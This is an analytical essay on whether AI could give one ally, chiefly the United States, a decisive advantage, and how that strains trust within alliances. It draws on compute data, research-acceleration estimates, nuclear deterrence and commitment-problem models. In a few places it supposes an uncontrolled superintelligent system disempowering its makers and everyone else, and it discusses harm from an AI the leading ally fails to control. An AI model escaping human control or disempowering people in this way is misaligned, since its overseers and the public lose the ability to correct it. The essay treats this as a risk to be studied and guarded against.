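# Trust between allies when AI could give one of them a decisive advantage

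## What allies promise each other, and what a decisive advantage would mean

In a defence alliance, states agree to help one another if an outsider attacks. NATO, which joins the United States and Canada to most of Europe, is the best-known example, and the United States has separate defence treaties with Japan, South Korea, Australia and the Philippines. Allies have always had to ask whether their partners would keep their word. If artificial intelligence (AI) made one member far stronger than every other state, the rest would also depend on its restraint, even in their own disputes with it. Some might accept that position, while others might try to avoid it by building their own AI or by seeking limits while the stronger state still had reasons to agree to them.

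The United States is currently the leading ally, meaning the member of its alliances that is ahead in AI. A weaker ally depends on the leading ally for the best AI. Britain, France, Japan and South Korea are weaker allies that are also middle powers, meaning they have real economic or military weight but cannot match the United States or China in AI.

### What a defence treaty covers

Rubin (2026), in *High, Dry and Allied*, describes a defence pact as a commitment to help defend an ally militarily after an unprovoked armed attack by a third state. Under Article 5 of the NATO treaty, members treat an armed attack on one of them in Europe or North America as an attack on all, but each then takes "such action as it deems necessary, including the use of armed force". Each government therefore decides for itself how much help is enough, and no higher authority can force it to act. Rubin notes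 that European members have been acutely aware of this since 2025, because Donald Trump has suggested that the United States might not defend allies that spend too little on their own defence.

The duty to help begins with an attack from outside. Article 5 does not limit a member's own strength, and defence treaties seldom do, since the other members usually wanted a strong partner. Early research on alliances, as Rubin summarises it, explained them as a way of pooling military resources against a common threat, and on that view an ally's growing power is welcome. Other early work described unequal alliances as a trade in which the stronger state provides protection and gains influence over the weaker state's policy. Some loss of independence is therefore a normal part of alliance. A member does not break a collective defence promise by building the world's largest AI industry or keeping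 its best models at home.

Most alliances also rest on more than calculation. Rubin cites experimental evidence that majorities in allied states feel a strong moral obligation to defend an ally under attack, and scholars have found habits of restraint and reciprocity among NATO members. But that obligation concerns defence against outsiders, so it is only indirect evidence of how a member would treat its partners once it no longer needed them.

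### Abandonment and entrapment

The political scientist Glenn Snyder gave the now-standard account of fear inside alliances in *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* (1984). States fear abandonment, in which an ally fails to help when needed, and entrapment, in which an ally draws them into a conflict or risk they did not choose. Snyder credited both terms to Michael Mandelbaum.

The remedies for being deserted by an ally and being drawn into its wars conflict. A government that fears desertion can show loyalty by backing its ally's policies and dropping conditions on its own support. But an ally that feels sure of support has less reason for caution, so the government becomes more likely to find itself in the ally's war. If the government keeps its distance instead, the ally begins to doubt it and may look for another partner. Snyder added that a vague commitment gives a state more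 bargaining power over its ally, but less over an adversary, than a firm and explicit one does.

Before 1914, for example, Britain's foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, understood that his country's tightening ties with France and Russia were alarming Germany, which feared encirclement. In Snyder's reading, Grey could do little to reassure Germany because he feared that France and Russia would then desert Britain. Guarding against abandonment left Britain more exposed to a war between the continental powers, like the one it entered in 1914.

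Allies seldom need each other equally. The European members of NATO depended on the United States directly, for their defence, while the United States depended on them only indirectly, through its interest in containing Soviet power. Snyder considered this a general feature of alliances between strong and weak states. If a leading ally today values its weaker partners largely because of a contest with a third state, it could need them less once it has won that contest outright.

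Scholars dispute how often entrapment happens. According to RAND's *Do Alliances and Partnerships Entangle the United States in Conflict?*, they have identified no war in which the United States fought for an ally that its own commitment had emboldened. Alliances did contribute less directly to American involvement in Korea, Vietnam and Libya, where the United States wanted to protect its reputation for keeping commitments or had adopted allies' interests as its own. These findings concern the alliance's strongest member, which can usually refuse safely, so they are less reassuring for a weaker ally that fears being drawn into the leading ally's quarrels.

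Snyder's two fears are that an ally will fail to help against an outside enemy or will pick a fight with one. A decisive advantage would add a third possibility, that the ally itself becomes the danger.

### What would make an advantage decisive

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Developers train these models on very large numbers of specialised chips in data centres. The computing power used to train or run a model is called compute. Training produces the model weights, the numbers that make up the finished model. Whoever holds the weights can run and alter the model, so a country that has them is in a much stronger position than one that uses the same model through a foreign company's servers.

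Superintelligence is hypothetical AI that is far better than humans at nearly all intellectual work. Adam Segal writes in *The AI Balance of Power*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, that it could arrive within three to five years if models keep improving predictably with size, data and compute. Many leaders of the frontier laboratories expect this improvement to continue, but other researchers are more sceptical.

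The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a "decisive strategic advantage" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* as technological and general superiority great enough for complete world domination. He was writing about AI systems and the projects that build them. For a state, a decisive advantage would mean a lead in power so large that it could impose its will on all other states and keep that position.

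This is a demanding standard. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that it depends on circumstances, since a technology that would have been enough to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough now. Domination may also require much more than the power to destroy, because the dominant state might have to be safe from every present and future attack. A country that could ruin all others but would be ruined in return would fall short. The definition does not include intentions, so a state could hold a decisive advantage and never use it, but its allies would still depend on that choice.

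Many advantages in AI matter without being decisive. The United States clearly leads, with forty notable models in 2024 by Segal's count, against fifteen from China and three from Europe. Yet France still governs itself and keeps its nuclear weapons despite this lead. Whether any lead in AI could grow into the power to overrule such a state is contested.

Market dominance is different again, because it belongs to companies. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Such positions let firms set prices and choose their customers, but Washington can't automatically use them to direct other states, because it needs the firms' cooperation first. Segal describes how the Pentagon and the AI developer Anthropic fell out in late 2025 and early 2026 over the use of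 AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons.

A supplier's leverage is the power to hurt others by withholding something. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, compare it to the position of oil producers in OPEC. They argue that a country or bloc with even a single-digit percentage of the world's AI infrastructure could probably do real harm if it could credibly threaten to take that share offline. Such a threat can win concessions, but it gives the supplier no new abilities and weakens as customers find substitutes.

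### Who holds what

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* has the newest figures for compute by country, from October 2026. Its estimates, based on customs records, put 72% of the AI compute acquired since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. The rest of the world, including all of America's allies, has less than a fifth. The gap has been widening. The American share of new compute reached 78% in the first half of 2026, according to 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a Taiwanese news report on the estimates. China's share is higher by number of chips, at about 18% of the world total, but many of them are low-performance models.

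An older pair of figures, about 75% for the United States and 15% for China, is still widely cited. It comes from a survey of large computing clusters that, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), covers only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer performance. The customs records give a similar American share by a quite different method, so the broad picture seems secure.

The allies have little AI computing power. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put the European Union's share of high-performance AI compute in 2025 below 5%. Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appear to have less computing power than one site that Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. Australia, Italy and South Korea had no major publicly known cluster in operation. Epoch AI describes the roles of Germany, Japan and France, which were leaders in conventional supercomputing, as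 marginal.

Location is also an imperfect guide to control. A data centre in Britain run by an American company remains largely a foreign operation, and the models on it fall behind unless the provider keeps updating them. The host government can still tax the operator, inspect the site and insist that certain data stay in the country, all of which is harder with a company that serves customers from abroad.

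Allies matter far more in making chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC, in Taiwan, fabricates almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). *GPU & AI Compute Intelligence*, a briefing from the supply-chain data firm WireScreen, gives approximate shares of leading-edge fabrication in 2025: 90% for Taiwan, 6% for South Korea and 3% for the United States. South Korean firms are also the main makers of the fast memory that AI chips need. Japan's strength is earlier in the supply chain, in the materials that go into chips. In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) find Japanese firms in many of the chain's layers, with a few positions in each.

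Two cautions apply to this list. First, Taiwan is not an American ally in the strict sense. Defense Priorities, a Washington think tank, reserves the word for states that have a formal defence treaty or fight on the same side in a war, and the United States has had no such treaty with Taiwan since 1980. Second, Liu and Turobov stress that the location of a company's headquarters or factory is not enough to establish government control. The Dutch or South Korean government may find that its national champion depends on foreign parts, customers and law.

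### How unequal the chances are

Among the allies, only the United States has the compute, companies and models to attempt to gain a decisive advantage directly. Poleg, working from Epoch AI's database of notable models, finds that the United States and China now account for nearly all of the estimated compute used to train frontier models. In principle, though, any ally could pull ahead. No defence treaty reserves the lead for the United States, and a British or Japanese breakthrough would raise the same questions for the United States that American progress now raises for Britain and Japan.

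A weaker ally would need an indirect route to a decisive advantage, such as a discovery that sharply reduced the compute a frontier model requires. There are some signs that this is possible. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, a small model whose developers selected and cleaned its training data with unusual care, matches Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly ninety times fewer parameters. But such a method would also help the country with the most compute, probably even more. Controlling a bottleneck would not be enough either. The Netherlands could slow everyone's progress by halting exports of ASML's machines, but it would still have no frontier model of its own.

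Spending heavily now would close the gap only slowly. CNAS (2026), another Washington think tank, found that chip production had come to limit new computing capacity, and that additional factories take years to build. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a large data centre takes about 24 months from approval to operation in the United States, 34 in Britain, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. More than a year after the European Commission announced its plan for AI "gigafactories", no construction had begun.

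Many middle powers have therefore set themselves a more modest aim. Segal describes them as hoping for an edge in some part of the AI supply chain, such as chips, energy or talent, and for large gains from using AI widely even if others invent it. He doubts this will be enough if AI systems become able to speed up AI research. The gap between leaders and followers could then widen with each generation of models, so that the middle powers never catch up.

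## Whether AI could give one ally a decisive advantage

People who expect AI to make one country dominant usually reason in steps. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, call this view the "dominance doctrine" and trace it through the statements of researchers, company heads and strategists. It has four premises:

1. AI systems take over most or all of the work of AI research.
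2. The leader's systems then improve faster than anyone else's, so its gap widens.
3. The leader turns better AI into military or economic dominance.
4. Other states can neither retaliate nor catch up.

All four premises have to hold. If each had an independent 70% chance of being true, the chance that all four were true would be about 24%. In practice the premises are linked, since very fast progress in AI research would make the later steps more likely. The doctrine also assumes that developers can keep superintelligence under control. Many experts doubt this and expect an uncontrolled system to disempower its makers along with everyone else. Others expect AI to replace much human labour and speed up science without producing weapons that let one state prevail over the rest.

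### How much AI research AI already does

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised that work. Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind the estimate, so the steep rise is probably more reliable than the exact percentages.

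METR, a research organisation that evaluates advanced AI, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees to assess how fast the company's models were improving, according to Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. The team concluded that the models were improving on well-defined tasks at roughly twice their previous pace, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the speed-up. The estimated pace is fragile, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous one depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and dropping to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models. Outsiders also cannot check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the team had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

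If the doubling is real, individual researchers must have sped up far more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, derives the size of that speed-up in three steps:

- A model's capability depends on both training compute and the efficiency of its algorithms. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
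- Better algorithms come from researchers' labour and from experiments, which also need compute. In a simple model that weights the two equally, the rate of improvement varies with the square root of labour. Improving two to three times as fast then takes four to nine times as much labour.
- Faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so keeping up the pace takes still more labour. Cotra's rough figure for today is ten times, close to the twelve times that Anthropic staff informally report.

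Two objections concern the cause of the speed-up. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) points out that a company with faster researchers has good reason to buy them more computing power for experiments. Counting that extra compute separately cuts AI's share of the acceleration to below half. The thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, begun in 2024, notes that OpenAI's models went through a similar doubling in 2024, around the introduction of reasoning models and before AI agents could help much with research. Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025 might be the same step happening later.

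Epoch AI tested more directly whether models can do research by themselves (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It asked frontier models to invent a training technique as good as one that humans had recently published and the models had never seen. In the human technique, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The models ran experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of chip time, and their best attempt achieved 15% of the human technique's gain.

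This is an early result from a comparison with a single human method, and it does not contradict Anthropic's figures. Models already write research software, assemble datasets and optimise measures that people have chosen. This could make researchers much faster even if people still supplied many of the important ideas. The dominance doctrine holds only if AI does nearly all of the work, including the inventing, and the evidence does not show that. But Claude's share rose so quickly in six months that a failure in October 2026 is weak evidence about what models will be able to do in 2027.

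### Whether the leader's gap would widen

According to the dominance doctrine, the quality of a country's best AI would eventually determine how fast its research advances, so even a small lead would compound. OpenAI's recent figures look at first like the start of this process. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed 13 of the company's models. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text, here OpenAI's own code, after the first stage of training. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, roughly seven times as fast.

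The explanation may be more ordinary. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), another pseudonymous commentator, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then fixed the problem, so two years of delayed gains arrived at once. Earlier scores fit this account. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same despite being almost three years apart.

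The same comparison shows how much the measure misses, because GPT-5.2 was a far more capable system. Kaplan explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to solve scientific problems and write code. Two broader capability indices show no matching break, according to Techkoll's Swedish news item *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), and METR researchers have so far offered only a hypothesis about why. The loss figures are therefore good evidence of a burst of progress at one company, but weak evidence that progress is now self-reinforcing.

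Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates two predictions that people often merge. The first is that AI will soon fully automate AI research, and the second is that progress will then run away. The METR findings made Davidson much more confident in the first but only moderately more confident in the second. For progress to run away, better AI must add research labour, which must produce more useful research, which must improve AI enough to start a larger round. A doubling of speed without a shortage of compute is evidence against the most severe bottlenecks, but shortages could still appear later. Some algorithms also help only in very large training runs, which would slow a company that had run out of new chips. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, guesses that this effect is small.

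Even runaway progress would widen the gap only if followers could not keep up, and so far they have stayed close. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, give a rough measure of the gap. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated how many days these models took to match the best closed models' earlier scores. On 3 December 2026 the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the usual lag at about four months in September. It also found that the length of task open models can handle was doubling every 3.9 months, against 5.5 months for closed models, so followers were gaining on that measure.

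However, the gap in ability can grow even if the lag in months stays the same. If the leader starts progressing twice as fast and a follower stays three months behind, that lag represents twice as much progress as before. Comparisons of public models also leave out models that companies keep for internal use, and a country seeking an advantage would have strong reason not to release its best system.

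Neither Kimi nor Ergo comes from a weaker ally, so for these allies the figures show only what they could download. Britain or Japan can have a model about three months behind the frontier for as long as foreign developers keep publishing theirs, but they would still need the chips to use it. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, suggests that China's shortage of compute might keep it uncompetitive even with the same models as the United States. This argument is stronger for most American allies, which have far less compute than China. A country with ten times as many chips as another could run roughly ten times as many copies of the same AI researcher.

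### From better AI to military power

Proponents of the dominance doctrine expect advanced AI to lead to missile defences that undermine nuclear deterrence, cyberattacks that disable an enemy's ability to strike back, and huge coordinated swarms of drones. No one has built these weapons. Governments would also have to obtain the AI from private companies. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) argues that this is a smaller obstacle than it looks, because the American government can buy what it needs and has already made military AI awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

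Time is a more serious obstacle. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes an argument by the political scientist James Fearon and other sceptics that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production. If an air defence system takes ten years to design, build and deploy, a three-month lead in software will have vanished long before the system is ready.

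The reply is that AI would speed up the building as well. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey that asked AI experts what would happen after AI outperformed humans at most tasks. More than half thought there was at least an even chance that technology would advance more than ten times faster within five years. If that applied to weapons, a ten-year programme might take one year, and a lead of several months would matter a great deal. Whether AI could give one ally a decisive military advantage therefore depends heavily on whether it can speed up factories, testing and construction as much as it speeds up research.

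### Why nuclear retaliation is hard to cancel

Patell and Guest consider a leading country's advantage decisive only if the country can reduce the expected harm from retaliation below an unacceptable level, because a country that would be ruined in return has no decisive advantage. They draw on work by Coates, Mitre and colleagues, and Winter-Levy and Lalwani to argue that this would require several demanding technical conditions. Coates concludes that even sole possession of powerful AI would be unlikely to bring a decisive advantage.

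An attacker would have to disable command systems, find the launchers and intercept any missiles that were still launched. Delaney points out that a state can isolate its nuclear command thoroughly from outside networks, which would defeat a disabling cyberattack. Physical sabotage, for example by tiny drones that jam launch mechanisms, would be unlikely to reach every weapon, and dozens of warheads might survive.

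Stopping nearly all the warheads would not be enough. If an attacker had a 99% chance of stopping each of 100 warheads, and each outcome was independent, the chance of stopping all of them would be only about 37%, and on average one would get through. The outcomes would not be independent if a single flaw could disable the whole force, so the sceptics' case depends heavily on command systems being isolated.

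Some analysts worry that AI could locate submarines and mobile missile launchers, which states hide to protect them from a first strike. Fearon answers that countermeasures could defeat such methods and that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. By contrast, the strategist Leopold Aschenbrenner, quoted by Amadori and colleagues, expects the advantage to be "decisive even against nuclear deterrents", partly because robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every opposing missile. Building on that scale would take time and be hard to conceal, so nuclear rivals could add warheads or find other ways to deliver them. The sceptics' argument is stronger for the early years of a lead. It is much harder to judge what would happen if one country stayed far ahead for decades.

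### Allies with and without nuclear weapons

Most of this debate concerns China and Russia. Britain and France also have nuclear weapons, though far fewer than the United States or Russia. Britain carries its own warheads only on submarines, while France has submarines and aircraft. Isolated command systems would protect these forces as they would protect larger ones, but an attacker would have fewer weapons to stop. An attacker with the same 99% chance of stopping each of 20 warheads would stop them all about 82% of the time. Britain is also more exposed to American decisions than France is, because its submarines carry American-made Trident missiles from a stock it shares with the United States.

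Britain and France have more reason to fear American pressure over trade terms or access to AI than an American nuclear attack. Their own nuclear weapons make it extremely dangerous to invade them or subjugate them outright, but are almost useless against such pressure, because nobody would believe a threat of nuclear war over trade or AI access.

Japan, South Korea, Germany and Australia have no nuclear weapons and rely on American ones to deter others. Those weapons do not protect them from the United States itself. If Russia and China could still devastate American cities, the United States would not have a decisive advantage, but it might still be able to impose its will on Tokyo or Berlin. So although the technical case about retaliation is a good reason to doubt world domination, it gives allies without nuclear weapons little reason to feel safe.

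None of these allies could defeat the United States today either. Its need for allied bases, markets and suppliers is part of what restrains it, and advanced AI could reduce that need even without neutralizing any Russian or Chinese nuclear weapons.

### Outgrowing the rest

A country might also become dominant without threatening anyone, if AI made its economy grow much faster than all others. A country with a quarter of world output, roughly the American share today, would have about 61% after ten years if it grew by 20% a year while everyone else grew by 3%. It could then outspend the rest of the world combined on defence, even if it spent the same proportion of its income on defence as they did. If it grew by 5% a year instead, its share would reach only 29%. Becoming dominant this way would therefore require far faster growth than any large modern economy has experienced.

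Nuclear weapons offer little protection against this, since there is no attack to retaliate against. The leading ally's partners might welcome the process for years, because they could buy better medicines, software and machines while their relative power shrank.

Rendall and colleagues say very fast growth depends on overcoming physical limits on resources. Energy, land and factories are slower to multiply than software. If allies could use the same AI, their economies would grow faster too and the difference in growth rates would stay small, so their access to the best models matters a great deal. At first, the leader would also still depend on Dutch lithography machines and Taiwanese chip factories. Proponents of the dominance doctrine expect AI to speed up chip design and production, which could eventually reduce this dependence.

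An economic lead would probably grow over years and be visible in public statistics. Allies would have more warning than they would of a sudden military breakthrough, and more time to bargain while the leader still needed them. But no single moment would force them to act, and a country with most of the world's industry could later build the interceptors and drones it could not afford at the start.

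### When governments believe in the advantage

Governments will have to act before anyone knows whether these premises hold. Patell and Guest argue that the threat of a decisive advantage may worry security officials more as AI improves, even if it remains deeply uncertain whether such an advantage is technically possible. Delaney estimates a chance of about 70% that China would expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone developed superintelligence. Allies start with more trust than a rival like China does, but they face the same uncertainty about what the technology can do.

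Observers also tend to treat a company's achievements as a state's. After AlphaGo, a program from the London laboratory DeepMind, beat the best human players at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated the firm's abilities as an extension of American power. Patell and Guest use this case to show that adversaries may assume close ties between companies and government where few exist. An ally could also overestimate these ties.

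AI is also harder to count than missiles or aircraft, as Rendall and colleagues note, and existing tests of its abilities are imprecise. Two governments could study the same public record and reach opposite conclusions about who is ahead and by how much. The best evidence may not be public, as Anthropic's redactions show. An ally that concluded from such a record that the United States was close to dominance might share less intelligence, spend heavily on its own models or look for other partners. Those responses would harm the alliance even if the ally was wrong, and Washington would struggle to prove that without opening its most secret projects to inspection.

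## Why a promise between allies may not be enough

The United States has already pledged, in the UN Charter and elsewhere, to respect other countries' sovereignty. It could also promise its allies that it would never use advanced AI to coerce them. But the allies would have to rely on that promise when the United States could break it with little consequence. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. A promise fails to reassure because whoever makes it will later have the power, and perhaps the motive, to break it. This can happen even when the promise is sincere and neither side is hiding anything.

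### The argument step by step

1. Allies restrain themselves towards each other partly because they need each other, value a reputation for keeping their word, and can make a partner pay for breaking it.
2. A decisive advantage would remove most of these reasons for the state that held it.
3. A state can be relied on to keep a costly promise only while it has reasons to keep it.
4. A promise of restraint made today might therefore not bind a state that later gained a decisive advantage, and its allies can foresee this now.

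The first premise allows for other motives. A government that kept its word on principle would still keep it after it no longer needed its allies. But allies cannot directly observe whether a government is principled. Decades of good behaviour are weak evidence, because a purely self-interested government would also have behaved well while it needed its allies.

The second premise is the most open to dispute. AI would end the leading ally's need for others only if it also replaced their bases, factories and markets, which could take much longer than building the AI. Reputation might lose its force sooner. Patell and Guest point out that states hold each other to account through repeated dealings, which works only if the injured side will have later chances to respond. They still expect reputation to matter somewhat, since a state that ruled by force would give up the goodwill it could have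 enjoyed by outgrowing everyone else instead. But they doubt that this loss would be enough by itself to make a promise credible.

A more solemn promise would not help much. In Patell and Guest's model, one state tries to persuade another that it will not exploit a coming advantage. A government that secretly planned to exploit it would be just as eager to make the promise, and might give up even more to be trusted, because it has more to gain if others leave it alone until it is ready. The promise restrains that government only if it would lose at least as much as it would gain by breaking its word.

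### Power shift and type shift

Patell and Guest describe two difficulties that a decisive advantage would make much worse. In the first, which they call "power shift", a penalty that deters a state today may be trivial to it after AI has transformed its economy and armed forces. Suppose a group of allies could cost the United States $300 billion a year by restricting trade. That is about 1% of today's US economy of roughly $30 trillion, but only 0.1% of an economy ten times as large. The way a government acts under today's constraints may also be poor evidence of how it would act without them.

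"Type shift" is a change in a state's intentions. In game theory, a state's type is a set of characteristics that others cannot see, which here means how much it would want to exploit a decisive advantage. Standard models assume that this type stays the same, but governments lose elections and replace officials, and leaders who stay in office may want more as more comes within reach. An ally could therefore judge the present government correctly and still be wrong about the one that eventually holds the advantage.

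Patell and Guest show that even a fairly small chance of a government becoming aggressive can undo its credible promise. Let *p* be the chance that a restrained government turns aggressive before it gains the advantage, *V* the harm it would then do to another state, and *c* the harm that state would suffer by fighting a preventive war now. The expected harm from waiting is *p* × *V*, so the threatened state prefers to wait only if *p* is no greater than *c*/*V*. If domination would be five times as bad as the war, that limit is 20%.

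### What carries over to allies

Patell and Guest wrote about American adversaries. They use "restraint" to mean that the United States would not threaten a rival state's survival even if it easily could. Allies start with more trust and mostly fear lesser harms, so the argument needs some adjustment to apply to them.

The power-shift problem applies to allies almost unchanged, because it depends on relative strength and not on friendship. It may even be worse for allies without nuclear weapons than for China, because the trade, bases and goodwill they rely on might lose their value to Washington before China lost its ability to retaliate.

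Public opinion restrains a government more when it deals with allies. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, but voters may react differently if the promise was to a friend. BSt Europe's *Unequal Trust, Shared Interests* (2026), a survey analysis from the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, reports that 72% of Americans consider Europe trustworthy and 73% want a deeper partnership with the European Union whichever administration is in office. Many of them would presumably object to coercing Denmark or Canada. But public opinion protects allies only while voters can still discipline their government. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) lists damage to liberal democracy among the main dangers of a race to superintelligence, alongside great-power war and loss of control over the AI.

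Allies start from a better position on type shift, the risk that a government's intentions change, because a friendly government has to change more before it becomes a threat. But many allies have organised their defence around American friendship and have few protections if they lose it.

Allies and adversaries differ most in how they would respond to doubts about a promise. An American ally is unlikely to start a preventive war against the United States, but it might build its own models, buy from other suppliers or share less intelligence. These hedges would harm the ally far less than a war would, so it needs much less suspicion to justify them. If a hedge did 5% as much harm to an ally as it would prevent, the ally would have reason to adopt it once the chance of that harm passed 5%. Allies may therefore start to hedge long before an adversary with the same doubts would consider fighting,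 although hedging is much less dangerous than war.

### Five different fears

"Distrust" of a leading ally can refer to at least five different fears, and a promise of restraint would address only some of them.

The fear of domination is that the leading ally would dictate a partner's laws, trade or foreign policy, or take its territory. Domination requires both overwhelming power and a willingness to use it against friends, so this is the fear a credible promise would do most to calm.

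An ally could miss out on the benefits of advanced AI even if its partner is not hostile. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, expects American companies to develop superintelligence in American data centres under American law. It says the United States could then produce, for example, 99% of world output. Even if the American economy grew 20% a year and the rest of the world's grew 3%, reaching that share would take about 37 years, and reaching it sooner would require much faster growth. But a weaker ally could suffer long before then if its companies had to compete with firms that had far better AI.

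Abandonment would take a new form. The leading ally might remain friendly but no longer need forward bases or partners' armies for its own safety, and lose interest in distant borders. It could also bargain away an ally's interests in a settlement with a rival. A good counterargument is that defending Estonia or South Korea now means risking a nuclear war, while a country with a decisive advantage could defend them at little risk to itself. Whether allies would be safer depends on whether the leading ally's interest in them fell faster than the risk of defending them.

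Entrapment could happen well before anyone has a decisive advantage. An ally that supplies chips or hosts data centres for the American AI effort might become a target in a conflict over it. Katzke and Futerman argue that the assumptions behind the race also make it dangerous, because if superintelligence would bring decisive military power and states put their survival first, a country that is losing has a reason to attack before it is too late. Patell and Guest add that a leading state might present an attack on a rival as the defence of an ally, much as the United States partly justified its 2025 strikes on Iran's nuclear programme as helping to defend another nation.

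European governments recently experienced some of this when the United States and Israel began a war against Iran in February 2026. According to Smeltz's *Transatlantic Publics Lose Confidence That Allies Will Help in Event of Attack*, an analysis for the Chicago Council on Global Affairs, Washington did not consult these governments beforehand but resented their refusal to take part. They stayed out of the fighting but still faced higher energy prices.

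The last fear is harm from an AI that the leading ally fails to control. The leading ally's good intentions would not prevent this harm, because it would be a victim too. An ally worried about this would want to know how carefully American companies test and contain their systems, and a pledge to respect its sovereignty would not address this fear. An American victory would not necessarily end the danger either. Franklin (2026), writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, expects that China would respond to an American lead by speeding up, and that desperate development is the most likely to produce an uncontrolled system. This applies to a lead that is large but not decisive, since a country with a decisive advantage could force others to stop.

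Measures against one fear can make another worse. Close cooperation with the American AI effort may protect an ally from exclusion and abandonment while exposing it to entrapment. Helping the United States move faster could secure the ally a larger share of the benefits but leave less time to make the systems safe.

### The Vassal's Wager

Many weaker allies may stay close to the United States. Recent scenario research on AI and middle powers calls this strategy the "Vassal's Wager", in which a state allies itself with a superpower, bets that the superpower will win the race to superintelligence, and trusts it to respect the state's sovereignty afterwards.

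For the bet to succeed, the protector has to develop superintelligence before its rivals, keep control of it and avoid a devastating war along the way. An ally could therefore be right about American intentions and still lose the bet because of an accident or a war. The protector would also have to stay kind afterward, and the weaker state would have no recourse if its protector changed its mind.

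The wager is attractive mainly because the alternatives are hard. No middle power has nearly enough compute to win the race itself, and none can stop the superpowers alone. A country that already depends on American weapons and intelligence can also make the wager simply by continuing its present policy.

The London think tank Chatham House considers aligning with an AI superpower a rational option for some countries, but calls it a bet rather than a hedge because it depends entirely on one country remaining willing and able to provide access for a long time. The junior partner may have to accept the superpower's standards and regulations even where its own public prefers others, and it may lose access to the rival bloc's technology and markets. Chatham House therefore advises countries that choose to align to put the terms in writing and track what they are giving up.

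Forethought is more hopeful about the bargaining position of these countries. It thinks it is unclear whether the United States or China will develop superintelligence first, and which would win the industrial expansion that followed. The United States therefore needs the help of Britain, Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, and they can ask for something in return. But this bargaining position may not last. If their help contributed to a decisive American victory, Washington would no longer need it, so they would have to get whatever they wanted before then. A promise to deliver it after the victory would bring back the commitment problem.

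Using the word "vassal" also assumes very fast AI progress and a single winner. If progress is more gradual, or several countries stay close to the frontier, weaker allies will keep much of their bargaining power and the wager will look like an ordinary unequal alliance.

### Why a promise might still hold

#### Shared institutions

Alliances rely on shared institutions as well as promises. NATO members plan together, place officers under a common command and depend on one another's bases. The political scientist G. John Ikenberry argued in *After Victory* (2001) that the United States used such institutions after 1945 to make its power acceptable to weaker states. They gave those states regular access to American decision-making and made sudden changes of policy harder. An American president who wanted to coerce an ally with AI would also need cooperation from officers, officials, companies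 and perhaps Congress, many of whom have worked with that ally for years.

These institutions have survived large differences in power, which is evidence in their favour. But in Ikenberry's explanation, a newly dominant country accepts limits because it expects its lead to shrink and wants a favourable order to outlast that lead. A country that expected to keep a decisive advantage would not have that reason to accept limits. AI systems could also take over work that now requires the consent of many people. Institutions are therefore likely to be most useful while the advantage is still uncertain, or if they can shape how the leading country builds and controls its AI.

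#### Little to gain from dominating friends

The United States already buys what its allies make, stations troops on their territory and usually has their diplomatic support. Conquering them would add little, and an economy transformed by AI would have even less need for anything it could seize from Belgium. In Patell and Guest's model, a promise holds when a country would lose at least as much as it would gain by breaking it. If a country would gain almost nothing by dominating a friend, even a slight loss of reputation or some trouble with voters could be enough to make it keep its promise. A shift in power therefore weakens a promise much less when the leading ally has hardly any reason to break it.

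This is a strong reply to the fear of total domination, but it is weaker against narrower demands for a base, a mineral deposit, a change in tax law or a piece of territory, because a leader may want such things badly and expect the friendship to survive the quarrel. It also offers no protection from exclusion, because a state with little to gain from its allies has little reason to share with them, even if it has little reason to attack them.

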